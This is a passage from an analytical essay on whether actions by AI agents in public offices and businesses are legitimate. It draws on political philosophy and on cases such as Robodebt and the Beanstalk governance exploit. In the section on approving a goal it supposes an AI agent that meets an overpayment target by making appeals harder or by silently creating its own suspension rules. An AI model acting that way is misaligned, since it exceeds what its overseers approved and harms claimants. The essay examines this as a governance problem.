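Suppose the café's owner had limited each order to 5,000 kronor, and Mona ordered 20,000 kronor worth of flour. Under the Model Law's approach, the order would count as the owner's. A supplier who had never seen the menu or the spending limit would probably have no reason to suspect a mistake, because cafés buy flour.

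The limit could still prevent the order if the owner built it into the payment system, so that larger payments needed a person's approval. An instruction to the AI agent would be a weaker safeguard, since the agent might misapply it. The owner could also tell suppliers that orders above 5,000 kronor need written confirmation from a named person, or agree on this with them in advance. A supplier who delivered without the confirmation would then find it hard to claim to have relied on the order.

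If the owner did neither, the limit would matter mainly inside the business. It would show that the order was unauthorised, and might support a claim against the company that supplied the AI agent. The owner should also act quickly after discovering the order, because if the café starts baking with the flour, a court may treat the purchase as accepted, whatever the limit was.

Job applicants are in a weaker position than suppliers. Someone who receives an offer from the shop's manager may resign from another job that day, and is unlikely to ask for proof that the manager is authorised to hire. If the business wants a person to approve each appointment, that person needs to do so before the AI agent sends the offer.

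Duet recommends a written record, called an Agent Capability and Authorization Profile, of what an AI agent may do in a particular deployment, under what conditions and with what oversight. The business can widen the permissions as the system proves reliable, or narrow them if it behaves badly. The profile would help staff know the limits and build them into the software. But a supplier who has filled large orders for months won't know that the business narrowed the permissions last week unless someone tells them. A supplier who isn't told is in much the same position as the seller of the printing machine.

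## What makes the exercise of power legitimate

Suppose a court upholds all 4,000 suspensions at the benefits office. The statute allowed them, and they count as the office's own decisions. The claimant with the mistyped postcode could accept the judgment and still dispute the legitimacy of her suspension by arguing that the office had no right to treat her like this.

### Believing in a right to rule, and having one

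Sociologists often define legitimacy by what people believe, as Max Weber did. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010), he thought a regime was legitimate when the people under it had faith in its authority and so were willing to obey. Their faith might come from tradition, a ruler's charisma or trust in legality. Weber wanted to explain why some social orders are more stable than others, and he thought faith held an order together better than self-interest or habit.

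This kind of belief is called perceived legitimacy. The benefits office may have a lot of it if claimants trust it to follow its rules, and a log proving that the AI agent did exactly as instructed could increase their trust. But neither trust nor distrust settles the normative question of whether the office has the right to rule them.

A legitimate decision can still be unjust. The philosopher John Rawls thought legitimacy made weaker demands than justice, so the claimant can't prove the decision illegitimate just by showing that the address rule is unfair. The office can't prove it legitimate just by showing that the country needs a benefits office, because an institution that is legitimate in general might sometimes act illegitimately, as Brinkmann (2023) points out in *The Intransparency of Political Legitimacy*.

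Arthur Applbaum describes legitimate authority as a moral version of Hohfeld's power, which creates a liability in the people under it but not necessarily a duty to obey. This fits the suspensions better than many philosophers' view connecting legitimacy with such a duty, because the office hasn't ordered the claimant to do anything. The question is then whether she is morally, as well as legally, liable to have her payments stopped in this way.

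### Consent

John Locke argued in the seventeenth century that nobody can come under another's political power without consenting, expressly or tacitly. On this account, a particular use of power can be legitimate without anyone reviewing it. For example, people who play chess online agree beforehand to lose if their clock runs out, so the loss is fair even if nobody reviews it.

Actual consent is hard to find. David Hume objected that most states began in violence and never asked for their subjects' consent. A benefit claimant does sign a form, which may mention automated processing, but she signs because she needs the money and no other office will pay it. In *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age*, Engin, Gordon and colleagues (2026) describe consent as "the appearance of consent produced by the absence of alternatives" when people have no practical ability to understand or shape the arrangement.

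Consent is more convincing as a basis for legitimacy when someone gives an AI agent a task of her own. Mateescu, in *Legitimate Delegation and the Preservation of Human Agency in Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), sets out five conditions for such delegation to be legitimate. The user must really authorise the task, not just accept a platform's general terms, and must be able to withdraw permission. There must be clear limits on what the agent may do. The user must be able to follow what it did and why, and to interrupt or reverse it. Relying on the agent must not weaken the user's ability to supervise it.

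These five conditions protect whoever delegates, which here is the benefits office. Its managers could carefully meet all of them without the claimant having agreed to anything.

Immanuel Kant and John Rawls based legitimacy on what people would accept under suitable conditions. Reasonable claimants might well accept a rule that stops payments to people who have moved away, since they also pay taxes. It is harder to see why they would accept a suspension without warning when the office could have sent a letter first. John Simmons, a modern follower of Locke, objects that the fact that people would agree to an arrangement shows at most that it is a good one, and that only their actual consent makes it legitimate.

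### Democratic authorisation

In democratic theories, power is legitimate when it comes from a process that people take part in as equals. Pure proceduralists think a fair democratic process is enough, whatever it decides. David Estlund objects that tossing a coin is also fair. Proceduralists can answer that a coin toss gives people an equal chance but no say, whereas democracy lets citizens govern one another as equals.

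On this view, legitimacy depends much more on whether the address rule carries out what parliament decided in the benefits law than on whether a human examines each claim. Members of parliament never examined individual claims, even when clerks did, so the lack of a human isn't a defect in itself.

A democratic decision about a law doesn't settle how the law applies to one person. Jean-Jacques Rousseau thought the general will, the citizens' shared judgement about the common good, went wrong when it was directed at a particular individual. Citizens can decide together that people who leave the country should lose a benefit, but they can't decide in the same way whether a particular woman has left. A person or system has to apply the law to her, and the vote in parliament doesn't show that this was done fairly.

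### Raz's service conception

Joseph Raz thought authority is justified by the service it provides to the people under it. According to his main test, the "normal justification thesis", a person normally has authority over others if they would probably act better on the reasons that already apply to them by treating that person's directives as binding than by deciding what to do on their own.

A hiker who wants to avoid avalanches will probably be safer obeying the closure signs than judging the snow herself. The signs might switch on automatically when sensors detect danger, with nobody watching. Raz's test doesn't rule out authority of this kind, because what matters is how well people do by following the signs. Rost (2026) notes in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* that the test does, however, assume that people can judge the authority's record for themselves.

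HMRC's travel-data checks would do badly on this test. Most of the families who wrongly lost their Child Benefit knew perfectly well which country they lived in, and had nothing to gain from deferring to a list of airline bookings. The same is true of the claimant and her address. (A dishonest claimant also knows where she lives, of course, which is why an office needs some way to check.)

The service conception also fits slightly awkwardly here, because it concerns directives. Raz's test applies directly to a letter telling claimants to report a change of address, but when the office stops their money, it is acting on them rather than directing them to do something. Rawls's theory suits such actions better because it is about justifying coercive power. It requires officials to exercise that power under a constitution whose essentials all reasonable citizens could endorse.

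### Good results alone

Jeremy Bentham judged laws by whether they made citizens happier. On a theory like his, an office could defend the suspensions by showing that the AI agent makes fewer mistakes than clerks did and saves money for other claimants. If the drawbacks of a human check outweighed its benefits, omitting it would make the process more legitimate. None of the other theories justifies unreviewed action so readily.

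Results can also favour democracy. Amartya Sen, for example, found that democracies prevent famines. But many people doubt that good results are enough to make power legitimate. John Danaher, a legal philosopher, points out that if only outcomes mattered, a court might be justified in treating witnesses cruelly to get more accurate evidence. Rawls and Jeremy Waldron object that arguments from total benefit convince mainly the people who benefit. The claimant who can't pay her rent has no obvious reason to accept the system just because it works well on average.

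Judging an office by its results is also difficult in practice, because someone has to decide which results count, and the office normally chooses the measures. Rost regards the argument from results as the strongest case for government by AI, but adds that it needs an independent standard and a way to notice failure. A log of correct executions isn't such a standard, because it would record 4,000 successes even if their results were bad.

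### Input, throughput and output

A related distinction in political science grew out of arguments about the European Union. In *Governing in Europe* (1999), Fritz Scharpf distinguished input legitimacy, or government by the people, from output legitimacy, or government for the people. Elections and public debate contribute to the first, and policies that solve people's problems contribute to the second. Rost cites Scharpf's argument that the EU relies almost entirely on output legitimacy, which makes its legitimacy vulnerable when people dispute the results.

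Vivien Schmidt added a third kind, throughput legitimacy, in *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited* (2013). It concerns the quality of the process between input and output, which Schmidt judges by whether it is effective, accountable, transparent, inclusive and open to consultation with the people concerned.

Correct execution belongs mainly here, as the benefits office shows:

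| Kind | What the claimant might ask | What a perfect log of executions adds |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Did people like me have any say in this rule? | Evidence that the software kept to the rule, whoever made it |
| Throughput | Did the office treat my case consistently and openly? | Strong evidence of consistency, and material for an auditor |
| Output | Did the right people lose their payments? | Very little, unless the rule and the data are sound |

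Even within throughput, the log covers only part of the process. It can't make up for the office's failure to consult any claimants before adopting the rule, or for nobody answering the phone.

Schmidt also argues that good results can sometimes make up for weak participation, and participation for disappointing results, but a better process can't make up for a lack of either. A corrupt or incompetent process can still damage both. If she is right, an office that applies its rules correctly avoids one way of losing legitimacy, but gains little if the rules are bad and nobody had a say in them.

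### Danaher's argument about algocracy

Danaher thinks a process can run well and still be illegitimate if people can't understand it. In *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), he uses "algocracy" for a system of government in which algorithms organise the data behind decisions, and so shape and limit what people can do within the system. His argument is short:

1. A legitimate procedure must let people take part in it and understand it.
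2. Growing reliance on algorithms reduces both participation and understanding.
3. Therefore this reliance threatens the legitimacy of public decisions.

Danaher illustrates the second step with Amazon's warehouses, where software puts each item wherever there is space. Books may end up next to kitchen goods, so workers need the software to find anything. They know the system's purpose is efficiency, but no person could keep track of how it works. Danaher doesn't think knowing the purpose is enough when a government uses coercion. Citizens need to be able to examine the factors behind a decision, though they don't need to understand every detail.

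Danaher thinks both process and results matter. He expects software to help understaffed agencies catch tax evaders, and perhaps to reduce some kinds of bias, but he worries that people will accept one useful system after another until nobody can follow how the state reaches its decisions.

Chomanski (2022), in *Legitimacy and automated decisions*, finds the first step too strong and weakens it. In the weaker version, legitimacy is a matter of degree, and a lack of understanding is a reason to think a decision is less legitimate, though other considerations can outweigh it. This seems more plausible, since few people understand how their income tax is calculated, yet the tax can still be legitimate.

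Chomanski still expects a lot of governments. He imagines a city that must consult the public before changing a law, and holds the meeting somewhere people can reach only by helicopter. Anyone is allowed to attend, but only rich people can afford to get there. A system that people could understand only after an expensive programming course has a similar fault, particularly if it mostly affects poor people.

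*The root of algocratic illegitimacy* (2025) offers a more fundamental reply, arguing that opacity undermines legitimacy only when it leads to violations of the public's rights or of obligations owed to the public. Algorithms don't seem to have such obligations, so standards developed for human rulers may apply to them with less force.

The first half of this reply is persuasive. It would be hard to say what was wrong with an opaque system that violated nobody's rights. The second half matters less for the benefits office, because the office has obligations even if its software has none. A claimant who can't find out why her payments stopped can't exercise the right to appeal that the office owes her.

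The address rule itself is easy to understand. Danaher's argument applies mostly to the AI agent's judgement about whether two spellings refer to the same flat.

### Lazar's duties of explanation

Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, bases the case for explanations on the community's need to know whether it is being governed properly. Many other arguments start from the individual's right to know why a decision went against her.

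Lazar defines power as the ability to shape other people's lives when they cannot do the same in return. To govern is to settle, implement and enforce the norms by which an institution works. Software concentrates this power. His example is COMPAS, a program that US courts have used to estimate whether defendants will reoffend. The head of the company that made it could affect bail decisions in dozens of jurisdictions by telling engineers to use another definition of fairness. At the benefits office, one manager's rule affected 4,000 households overnight.

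Lazar argues that governing power is legitimate only if reasonably competent members of the community can determine that it is. He calls this the publicity requirement. The powerful must therefore explain to everyone in the community how they make decisions. According to a summary in *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024), they must reveal the decision rule and show that the training data are suitable evidence, that the process is robust, and that the system can make the right decisions for the right reasons.

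By this standard, the office would have to publish the address rule and explain why it treats a mismatch as evidence that someone has moved. The explanation would be unconvincing, because people often mistype postcodes. A log that only auditors can see wouldn't meet the standard, however accurate.

Brinkmann challenges the idea behind the publicity requirement, arguing that power can be legitimate or illegitimate even when ordinary observers cannot know which. He describes a talented student from a poor background whose college discriminates against him in subtle ways. The student drops out, and everyone, perhaps including him, concludes that he lacked ability. The people around him cannot see the injustice. Because injustice can make power illegitimate, illegitimacy can be hidden too.

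If an unjust college can look exactly like a fair one, people at the fair college may not be able to tell that theirs is fair. Zhao's proof about the missing email similarly used two months that produced identical records. A strict publicity requirement might then leave almost no institution legitimate, which is a problem for Lazar.

Lazar could accept less than certainty, because an explanation that exposes some injustices is worth having even if it can't expose them all. Suppose the office published its suspensions by type of housing, and most of them affected people in flats, whose addresses have more than one common spelling. No single claimant could have noticed this pattern. Brinkmann's point that some injustices take statistical work to detect is, if anything, a good reason to publish the statistics.

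### Four institutional requirements

Engin and colleagues turn ideas like these into requirements for public institutions. They argue that governing well takes both ability and legitimacy, and that a state with only the first achieves "authoritarian efficiency". They mean much more by legitimacy than Marino and colleagues' formal condition that a power must back every ability. An arrangement has to meet four requirements:

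- **Accountability.** Someone bears responsibility for using the power, and others can sanction, remove or overrule them. Keeping logs that people can inspect doesn't satisfy this.
- **Traceable authority.** An unbroken chain of authorisation connects the decision to the people it governs. (Engin and colleagues also hold that this chain must end in a human.)
- **Consent.** The authority comes from the people subject to it, and they have a real capacity to understand and shape how it works.
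- **Revisability.** People can contest decisions, and the institution can find and correct its errors.

The second requirement can fail in unexpected places. In the UK, the Scottish and Welsh governments run their own health services, but the UK Parliament controls the data protection and medical device laws that govern AI used in them. Engin and colleagues argue that authority over such a system lies outside the government that voters elected to manage the service. The same problem might arise if a benefits office used a national ministry's software to run a regional benefit, even if every official followed the rules.

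They also warn that decisions in a welfare system may together disadvantage one group, even if each decision is open to challenge. An appeal by one person in a flat wouldn't reveal the problem with spellings.

Engin and colleagues claim that the four requirements depend on one another and fail together wherever the chain of authority breaks, but their own example makes this doubtful. A patient in Scotland can still complain about a decision and get it corrected, and a minister still answers for the service, even though authority over the software is hard to trace. Treating the requirements as separate tests seems more useful. The invented office does badly on consent, and on revisability if claimants can't reach anyone, but its authority may be easy to trace.

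### Six dimensions, and why expertise isn't enough

Rost proposes a broader test for any plan to give an artificial system a role in government, and applies each part of the test to an existing institution.

| Dimension | What the arrangement needs | Tried on |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | A basis for authority beyond greater skill | COMPAS in a Wisconsin sentencing case |
| Accountability | Openness, a duty to justify decisions, and sanctions | Central banks |
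| Corrigibility | People who can correct it or shut it down | Roman dictators and emergency powers |
| Non-domination | Effective ways for the governed to contest and control it | The European Commission |
| Subsidiarity | Power only over tasks that lower levels can't manage | EU rules that let national parliaments object to draft laws |
| Resilience | Failures that stay contained | Financial regulation after 2008 |

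The first dimension includes Estlund's point that knowing better than other people doesn't give someone the right to rule them. He calls the opposite assumption the "expert/boss fallacy". A doctor may know what her neighbour should eat, but she can't order him to eat it. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Wisconsin's highest court let judges consult the reoffending-prediction program COMPAS, with warnings about its limits, but wouldn't let it determine a sentence. Rost argues that even if COMPAS had predicted reoffending better than judges, its accuracy would not have given it the right to decide on anyone's liberty.

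Likewise, if the benefits office's AI agent matches addresses more accurately than any clerk, the office has a good reason to use it, but the right to stop payments must come from something other than accuracy.

Rost mainly examines a hypothetical superintelligent system with a limited role in government. For structural reasons, the system fails four of the six dimensions: legitimacy, non-domination, subsidiarity and resilience. Legitimacy and non-domination are the hardest to repair, because people couldn't follow the system's reasoning or effectively contest its decisions. Rost also finds that safeguards which normally work separately would weaken together. A central bank may explain itself poorly, but legislators can still question its governor and appoint a new one. If nobody can judge an AI system's performance, it becomes difficult to question or replace.

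An AI agent that compares addresses is very different from this, because any official can check an address. But one of Rost's warnings does apply to ordinary offices. When a system does well, legislators give it another task, then another. Each step seems sensible, and they can end up handing over the whole service without anyone ever deciding to do so.

Rost considers the objection that the test guarantees its own result because it applies theories made for human governments to something defined as beyond human understanding. He replies that the test gives mixed results for existing institutions. Central banks, for instance, largely satisfy accountability, while emergency powers strain corrigibility. This is a fair reply, but the test is supposed to reject any proposal that fails on even one dimension, and Rost admits that real institutions don't fully satisfy all six. Applied strictly,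 the test would count against many offices run entirely by people. It works better for comparing an AI agent with the arrangement it would replace.

### What experiments find

Researchers have also measured perceived legitimacy, usually by asking people to judge hypothetical decisions. In *Artificial intelligence for political decision-making in the European Union*, Starke and Lünich (2020) ran a preregistered online experiment with 572 people that compared decisions made by EU politicians, an AI system, and both together. Participants rated politicians acting alone highest on input legitimacy. They saw no difference between politicians alone and politicians working with AI on throughput or output legitimacy, but tended to regard AI as illegitimate when it decided alone.

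Martin and Waldman (2022), in *Are Algorithmic Decisions Legitimate?*, studied how legitimate companies' algorithmic decisions seem to people. They varied the details of short scenarios, including the importance of the decision, the data behind it, the safeguards and the result. Good results made decisions seem more legitimate. Notices and impact statements generally didn't help, but an appeal process made bad results more acceptable. Most of these gains disappeared when the algorithm relied on something arbitrary or morally dubious, such as the day of the week or a person's race.

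The same researchers studied public decisions in *Governing algorithmic decisions* (2022). Human oversight raised the perceived legitimacy of algorithmic decisions, even ones likely to contain significant errors, with the largest effect in serious matters such as parole and healthcare. Horvath, James and colleagues (2023) tested a task closer to the work of AI agents, processing visas and parking permits. In their preregistered UK experiment, more human involvement tended to make people more willing to accept AI but had less influence on whether they thought it fair.

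These are early studies, and most participants would have been thinking of a scoring program, not an AI agent that opens a file and changes the record. Opinions may have shifted as people have become used to AI. Someone judging a scenario on a screen may also react differently from someone whose own payment hasn't arrived.

### What beliefs can show about legitimacy

Findings like these matter to an office that depends on cooperation, because claimants who think a process is illegitimate may stop reporting changes of address, which would make the office's databases less accurate. *Public Constitutional AI* (2024) suggests that making the reasons for decisions public, which philosophers usually defend on normative grounds, probably also strengthens people's belief in the institution.

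Public approval can't show that an office has the right to act. Even if 80% of people approved of the address rule, most of them would never have claimed the benefit, and their approval wouldn't amount to consent by the woman who lost her payment. On Raz's theory, or Bentham's, approval matters only as evidence that the system works. Low approval doesn't show that the office lacks the right to act either, since people may dislike a fair procedure because they have misunderstood it.

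The political theorist David Beetham takes a position between Weber and the philosophers. He thinks power is legitimate when it can be justified in terms of people's beliefs, not simply because they believe it is legitimate. This makes experiments more useful, because they can help identify those beliefs. Martin and Waldman's participants seem to have believed that an appeal matters and that arbitrary criteria are unacceptable. An office that stops payments over a typing error and offers no quick appeal would violate standards the public already holds, even if nobody has heard of the rule.

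People rated decisions as more legitimate when a human was involved, even if the decisions were likely to be wrong. This finding calls for more caution because an office could exploit it by adding an official who approves everything without reviewing it. That would increase perceived legitimacy without helping claimants.

Researchers usually check whether an explanation makes people trust a system more. Experiments could test Lazar's requirement more directly by giving one group an explanation of a sound rule and another group an equally clear explanation of a bad one, such as the address rule. If the explanations worked as Lazar wants, approval would be lower in the second group.

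## From approval to legitimacy, premise by premise

The benefits office could answer the claimant with a short argument. The right people approved the address rule, the AI agent did exactly what they had approved, and so the suspension was legitimate. Written out in full, the argument has five premises:

1. Whoever approved the action has legitimate authority over the matter.
2. They gave the approval properly.
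3. The approval covers this action in these circumstances.
4. The action matches what they approved.
5. It makes no difference who or what carries the action out.

Therefore the action is legitimate.

In this argument, legitimacy passes from an approval to every action taken under it. A good log can provide much of the proof for the fourth premise, correct execution. The fifth depends on what a person in the process would have contributed, which is a separate subject. The other three concern the approval itself, so even a perfect record of what the software did can't establish them.

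### The case for the argument

Suppose parliament raises every state pension by 3%, and a program multiplies a million pensions by 1.03. Nobody reviews the individual pensions, and it is hard to see what a reviewer would look for. The statute fixes the amount, and a clerk who gave one pensioner 4% out of kindness would be breaking the law.

The argument also has some merit where clerks affect the outcome. In an office with twelve clerks, whether "14/2 Mill Rd" counts as the same home as "Flat 2, 14 Mill Road" may depend on who opens the file, and perhaps on the time of day. A single program that gives the same answer each time treats people with the same facts alike.

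Some officials are also the main threat to the rule they apply. An official who can delay a building permit can demand a bribe to issue it on time, and one who dislikes foreigners can deliberately lose their files. If software issues the permit as soon as the applicant meets the conditions, the outcome is closer to what the legislature approved than when an official handled it. Albania's government presented its virtual minister, Diella, as a remedy for this kind of corruption.

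Removing the official doesn't help if the bias is in the rule. Ramos and Stojmenova Duh, a former UNESCO official and a former Slovenian minister, describe a Dutch system that wrongly accused roughly 35,000 families of childcare benefit fraud. It treated dual nationality and foreign-sounding names as signs of risk, so applying its rules consistently still discriminated against people with either.

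### Authority over the matter: Robodebt

Between July 2015 and November 2019, Australia's federal government ran an automated scheme, soon known as Robodebt, to recover benefits it believed it had overpaid. The summary of the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021) describes the method. The software took a person's income from tax records and spread it evenly over the fortnights of the period under review. It then compared this average with the income the person had reported for each fortnight on benefit. If the average was higher, the person had to explain the difference or incur a debt.

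A hypothetical student earns A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then stops work and claims a benefit for the other half. She correctly reports no income while on the benefit. Her A$13,000 for the year averages A$500 over 26 fortnights, so the software calculates A$500 of undeclared income for every fortnight she claimed. Students were especially exposed to this error because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide, as an expert for the royal commission on the scheme pointed out in The Conversation.

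The government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* (Carney, 2026) reports the royal commission's higher count of 794,000 debts against 526,000 people.

The law based benefits on what people actually earned or received in each fortnight, so an average couldn't prove a debt. The government conceded this in November 2019, in a case brought by Deanna Amato. In its order, which The Canberra Times quotes, the court found "no probative material" to support the assumption that she had earned her income evenly. Victoria Legal Aid, which represented her, says the government also conceded that it had no right to charge her a 10% penalty or seize her tax refund.

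In 2021 the Federal Court declared that debt decisions based solely on averaging were "not validly made". It approved a settlement of A$112 million, on top of refunds. In June 2026, after the royal commission uncovered new documents, the court approved a further settlement of up to A$548.5 million. Neither the Amato case nor the class action went to a full trial, because the government had stopped defending the method.

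The scheme did have Cabinet's approval. The Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026) quotes the royal commission's account of how it came about. In late 2014, lawyers at the social services department warned that averaging might not fit the legislation. A minute to two ministers in February 2015 mentioned that the law would have to change, and one of them, Scott Morrison, agreed that the departments should work on it. By March, the proposal that Cabinet would approve did not mention averaging. It stated that no legislation was needed and, falsely, that the way the government assessed income would stay the same.

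Cabinet had authority to recover overpaid benefits. But a statute determined what counted as an overpayment, and Cabinet can't amend a statute. So the truth of the premise about authority depends on how one describes "the matter". The premise is true if the matter is recovering overpayments, but false if it is creating debts out of average incomes, which only parliament had authority to do. A department defending its AI agent will prefer the broader description.

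### Why running well made it worse

Robodebt involved no AI. InDaily's *Surge in Centrelink robodebt complaints a ‘red flag’ for watchdog* (2023) reports that a Deloitte partner who studied the system for the royal commission found it "relatively basic" and unable to learn from its mistakes. According to iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*, the commission called the automation "extremely rigid" because its rules stayed in place until someone changed them.

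Before Robodebt, the government already matched tax and benefit records, but officials then investigated. Carney describes Robodebt as little more than the same process without the human investigation. According to *Robodebt*, a page by the Australian Greens, a political party, debt notices peaked at 20,000 a week in 2017.

Reliability was a disadvantage here. A program that crashed every other day would have sent out fewer unlawful demands.

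People who challenged their debts often won, and the tribunal that heard their appeals repeatedly rejected averaging. But each ruling covered only one person's debt, and the software went on applying the same rule to everybody else. Carney accuses the government of gaming the appeal system to avoid accountability. It took a court case on a point of law to stop the scheme.

### If parliament had changed the law

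Carney considers a future scheme with all of Robodebt's features except its illegality, and doubts that the accountability system of the time would have ended it without a change of government.

If parliament had passed the amendment the lawyers called for, the debts would have been valid, but the student would still have had to repay benefits because of income she hadn't earned while receiving them. Someone who thinks a fair democratic process is enough for legitimacy might accept that the government had legitimate authority to collect the money. On Raz's view the scheme would still lack that authority, since the student knew her own earnings far more accurately than the averaging software estimated them. Legal power may be necessary for the premise about authority, but it is not sufficient under most theories of legitimacy.

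Parliament did later legalise a different unlawful method, income apportionment, which divides wages that straddle two benefit fortnights. If someone earns A$700 in a week, with three days in one benefit fortnight and four in the next, the method assigns A$300 to the first and A$400 to the second. Parliament of Australia's *Miscalculation* reports that officials had used the method unlawfully since at least 1991 and couldn't find out when or why the practice began.

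Australia's *Social Security and Other Legislation Amendment (Technical Changes No. 2) Act 2025* retroactively validates decisions that would be invalid only because of apportionment. It expressly excludes Robodebt and leaves some existing claims under the general law open.

So an official's calculation from 1995 may have become valid thirty years later. Legitimacy is much harder to backdate. When the official made the calculation, no law allowed it, and the person who lost money could rightly have objected. In the Office of Impact Analysis's summary, the government's case for the Act is that apportionment was still a reasonable way to work out entitlements from evidence such as payslips, and that certainty is valuable. That is a fair defence of a method that moves real earnings by a few days, but it relies on the method being roughly accurate and does not show that the official had any authority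 in 1995.

### Proper approval: the Beanstalk vote

Beanstalk is a cryptocurrency project that issues a digital coin meant to stay close to one US dollar. In 2022, programs on the Ethereum blockchain held its money and ran its votes. People who deposited funds got votes in proportion to their stake, and the software carried out any proposal that won enough of them. Beanstalk used no AI agent, but it is an unusually pure example of the argument because no official had to approve or carry out the result.

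On 17 April 2022, someone took out a flash loan, which Blockworks' *Algo Stablecoin Protocol Beanstalk Cut Down by Governance Hijack* puts at more than $1 billion. Software grants flash loans without security because the borrower must repay within the same transaction. If the repayment fails, the software cancels the whole transaction, including the loan. *Clever Cryptocurrency Theft* (Schneier, 2022) explains that the loan gave the borrower a controlling stake in Beanstalk, which he used to approve a transfer of the project's funds to his own wallet.

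Fortune (2022) reports that the attacker emptied the account in 13 seconds. The analytics company PeckShield estimated the loss at $182 million and the attacker's net gain at $80 million. The development team, Beanstalk Farms, put the theft of users' assets other than Beanstalk's own coins at about $77 million (*Beanstalk Governance Exploit*, 2022).

The software counted the votes correctly and carried out the result as written. If there was a fault, it lay in the approval. Projects like this usually tie votes to money on the theory that people with a stake will vote carefully because they lose money if the project fails. The attacker held the stake for seconds and stood to lose nothing when the project collapsed, so the holdings that the rule counted were no longer a sign of commitment. Company lawyers know a milder version, "empty voting", in which someone borrows shares to vote at a meeting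 without bearing the risk of owning them.

An approval can also go wrong when someone changes the text being approved. In May 2022, holders of the collapsed cryptocurrency Luna were voting on a plan to relaunch its blockchain, Terra. Fortune (2022) reports that the founder, Do Kwon, amended the plan after many people had already voted, changing how many new tokens different groups would get. Figment, a company with 1.5% of the voting power, voted no partly for this reason, objecting that a proposal should not be a "living document" during a vote.

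An office that uses AI agents could prevent the Terra problem with ordinary security. If a manager's signature covers a fingerprint of the exact instruction, a later edit invalidates the signature. This would not have protected Beanstalk, where the text stayed the same and the votes were real. It wouldn't have helped the Australian Cabinet either, since ministers approved a genuine document containing a false account of the scheme.

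### "Code is law"

One reply is that nothing went wrong at Beanstalk. The American lawyer Lawrence Lessig popularised the phrase "code is law" in 1999 to point out that software can regulate behaviour much as law does. Some cryptocurrency users turned it into the principle that whatever the program allows is legitimate. FX Empire reported a version of this view, in which the transfer was not a hack because the programs and voting procedures had worked as designed.

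The best defence of the principle rests on consent. Anyone could read Beanstalk's code before depositing money, and many people chose such systems because they didn't want officials deciding what the rules were supposed to mean. If the losers can appeal to the purpose of the voting rule, someone has to interpret that purpose, and that person becomes the kind of official those users wanted to avoid.

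However, anyone who holds the principle consistently has to accept that the attacker owned the money and owed nobody an apology or a refund. Beanstalk Farms described the flaw as previously unknown, so the principle also implies that depositors consented to losing their savings to whoever noticed it first, which stretches the idea of consent a long way.

The principle also makes no distinction between a rightful user and a thief. Software accepts a correct password even if it was stolen, so under this principle an intruder who suspended 4,000 payments at the benefits office would be acting legitimately as long as the system let him. Institutional power would mean only the ability to perform an action, and "unauthorised" would apply only to actions the program had blocked.

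Some people do accept the consequences. In 2016 an attacker drained The DAO, an investment fund run by software on Ethereum. Most users moved to a version of the ledger that reversed the theft, while a minority kept using the original ledger, which left the theft in place.

Beanstalk's community did not take that view. The developers switched off the voting system and paused the project. "Code is law" would allow this too, if the code gave them the means. After nearly four months, holders of more than 99% of the voting tokens backed a relaunch, according to The Block's *Beanstalk stablecoin relaunches four months after $182 million exploit*. Control moved to a digital wallet that needs several people's signatures, until the project could build a safer voting system. Beanstalk Farms' *BIP-21 Proposal Announcement* (2022) shows that voting on the relaunch was due to stay open for up to a week,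 so holders had time to read what they were approving.

This response is evidence about perceived legitimacy. Ozuna, Dhillon and Kaur (2026), in *Reflexive Ethnography of Digital Legitimacy*, found something similar after a $600 million theft from another blockchain community, whose members relied on people, reputations and shared stories to restore faith in a supposedly automatic system. A vote can't prove that the attacker did wrong. But anyone who bases the code's authority on users' acceptance has to consider what those users accepted, which apparently wasn't the code alone.

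### Approving a goal

Even when someone with the authority to approve an action has properly given approval, an agent's action can fall outside what that approval covers. Broad goals make this hard to judge. Ramos and Stojmenova Duh quote the United Arab Emirates' plan for government AI that "analyzes, decides, executes, and improves in real time", where almost anything could count as an improvement.

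If the manager at the benefits office drops the address rule and tells the AI agent to reduce overpayments by 10%, the agent could send reminders, ask for payslips, suspend everyone with a mismatched postcode, or make the appeal form so long that people give up. All of these might reduce recorded overpayments, and the manager has considered none of them. A human assistant with the same instruction would rule out lengthening the appeal form by guessing what her boss would tolerate. An AI agent may guess well too, but the manager's approval covers its action only if the guess was right, and the log of the action won't show whether it was.

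Almeida, Filgueiras and Mendonça (2026), in *Governing AI Agents with Democratic ‘Algorithmic Institutions’*, raise the deeper concern that AI agents blur the line between a structure of rules and what happens inside it. They have argued for some years that algorithms are institutions because they provide rules that structure how people interact and who gets what. AI agents also carry out tasks within such rules, so the same system can both set the rules and take part in applying them.

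The spelling of addresses shows how that could happen without anybody planning it. Suppose the AI agent treats the two versions of the Mill Road address as different homes, and does so in every similar case. Each decision looks like execution, but over thousands of cases the agent has made a rule for the office that people lose their payments if one database writes their flat number after a slash. No official adopted that rule or knows it exists.

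Clerks do this too. The political scientist Michael Lipsky argued in 1980 that the habits of teachers, police officers and welfare workers add up to public policy, whatever the official policy may be. But clerks' habits differ, so a claimant who is unlucky with one may do better with another, and colleagues can notice that they disagree. A single model can apply the same habit to every claimant, so the consistency that supported the argument earlier also means that a mistake can affect as many people as a regulation does.

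Almeida and colleagues probably overstate the point when they call these rules constitutive. A constitutive rule in Searle's sense would make something count as a lawful suspension, but the way an AI agent reads slashes doesn't do that by itself. The office's rules and the statute have to do that. The agent still makes rules in effect, which is a problem because an office often has to publish rules or consult people before making them in law. Approval to carry out a rule doesn't include permission to skip those steps for new ones.

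They recommend that people define and record an AI agent's objectives, so that responsibility stays traceable to humans. This would help with the 10% instruction, since everyone could see who gave it, but the slash rule would still be missing from the record. To record that rule too, the office would have to collect the agent's interpretations, and someone with the right authority would have to adopt or reject them. Once an official adopts the slash rule, a suspension under it is ordinary execution again, and the claimant at least has a rule to object to.

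### Approvals that outlast their reasons

The system that cancelled Australian job seekers' payments had a valid approval until the law changed in 2022. The law now lets officials choose whether to cancel a payment, and an approval to do what the law requires doesn't cover that choice.

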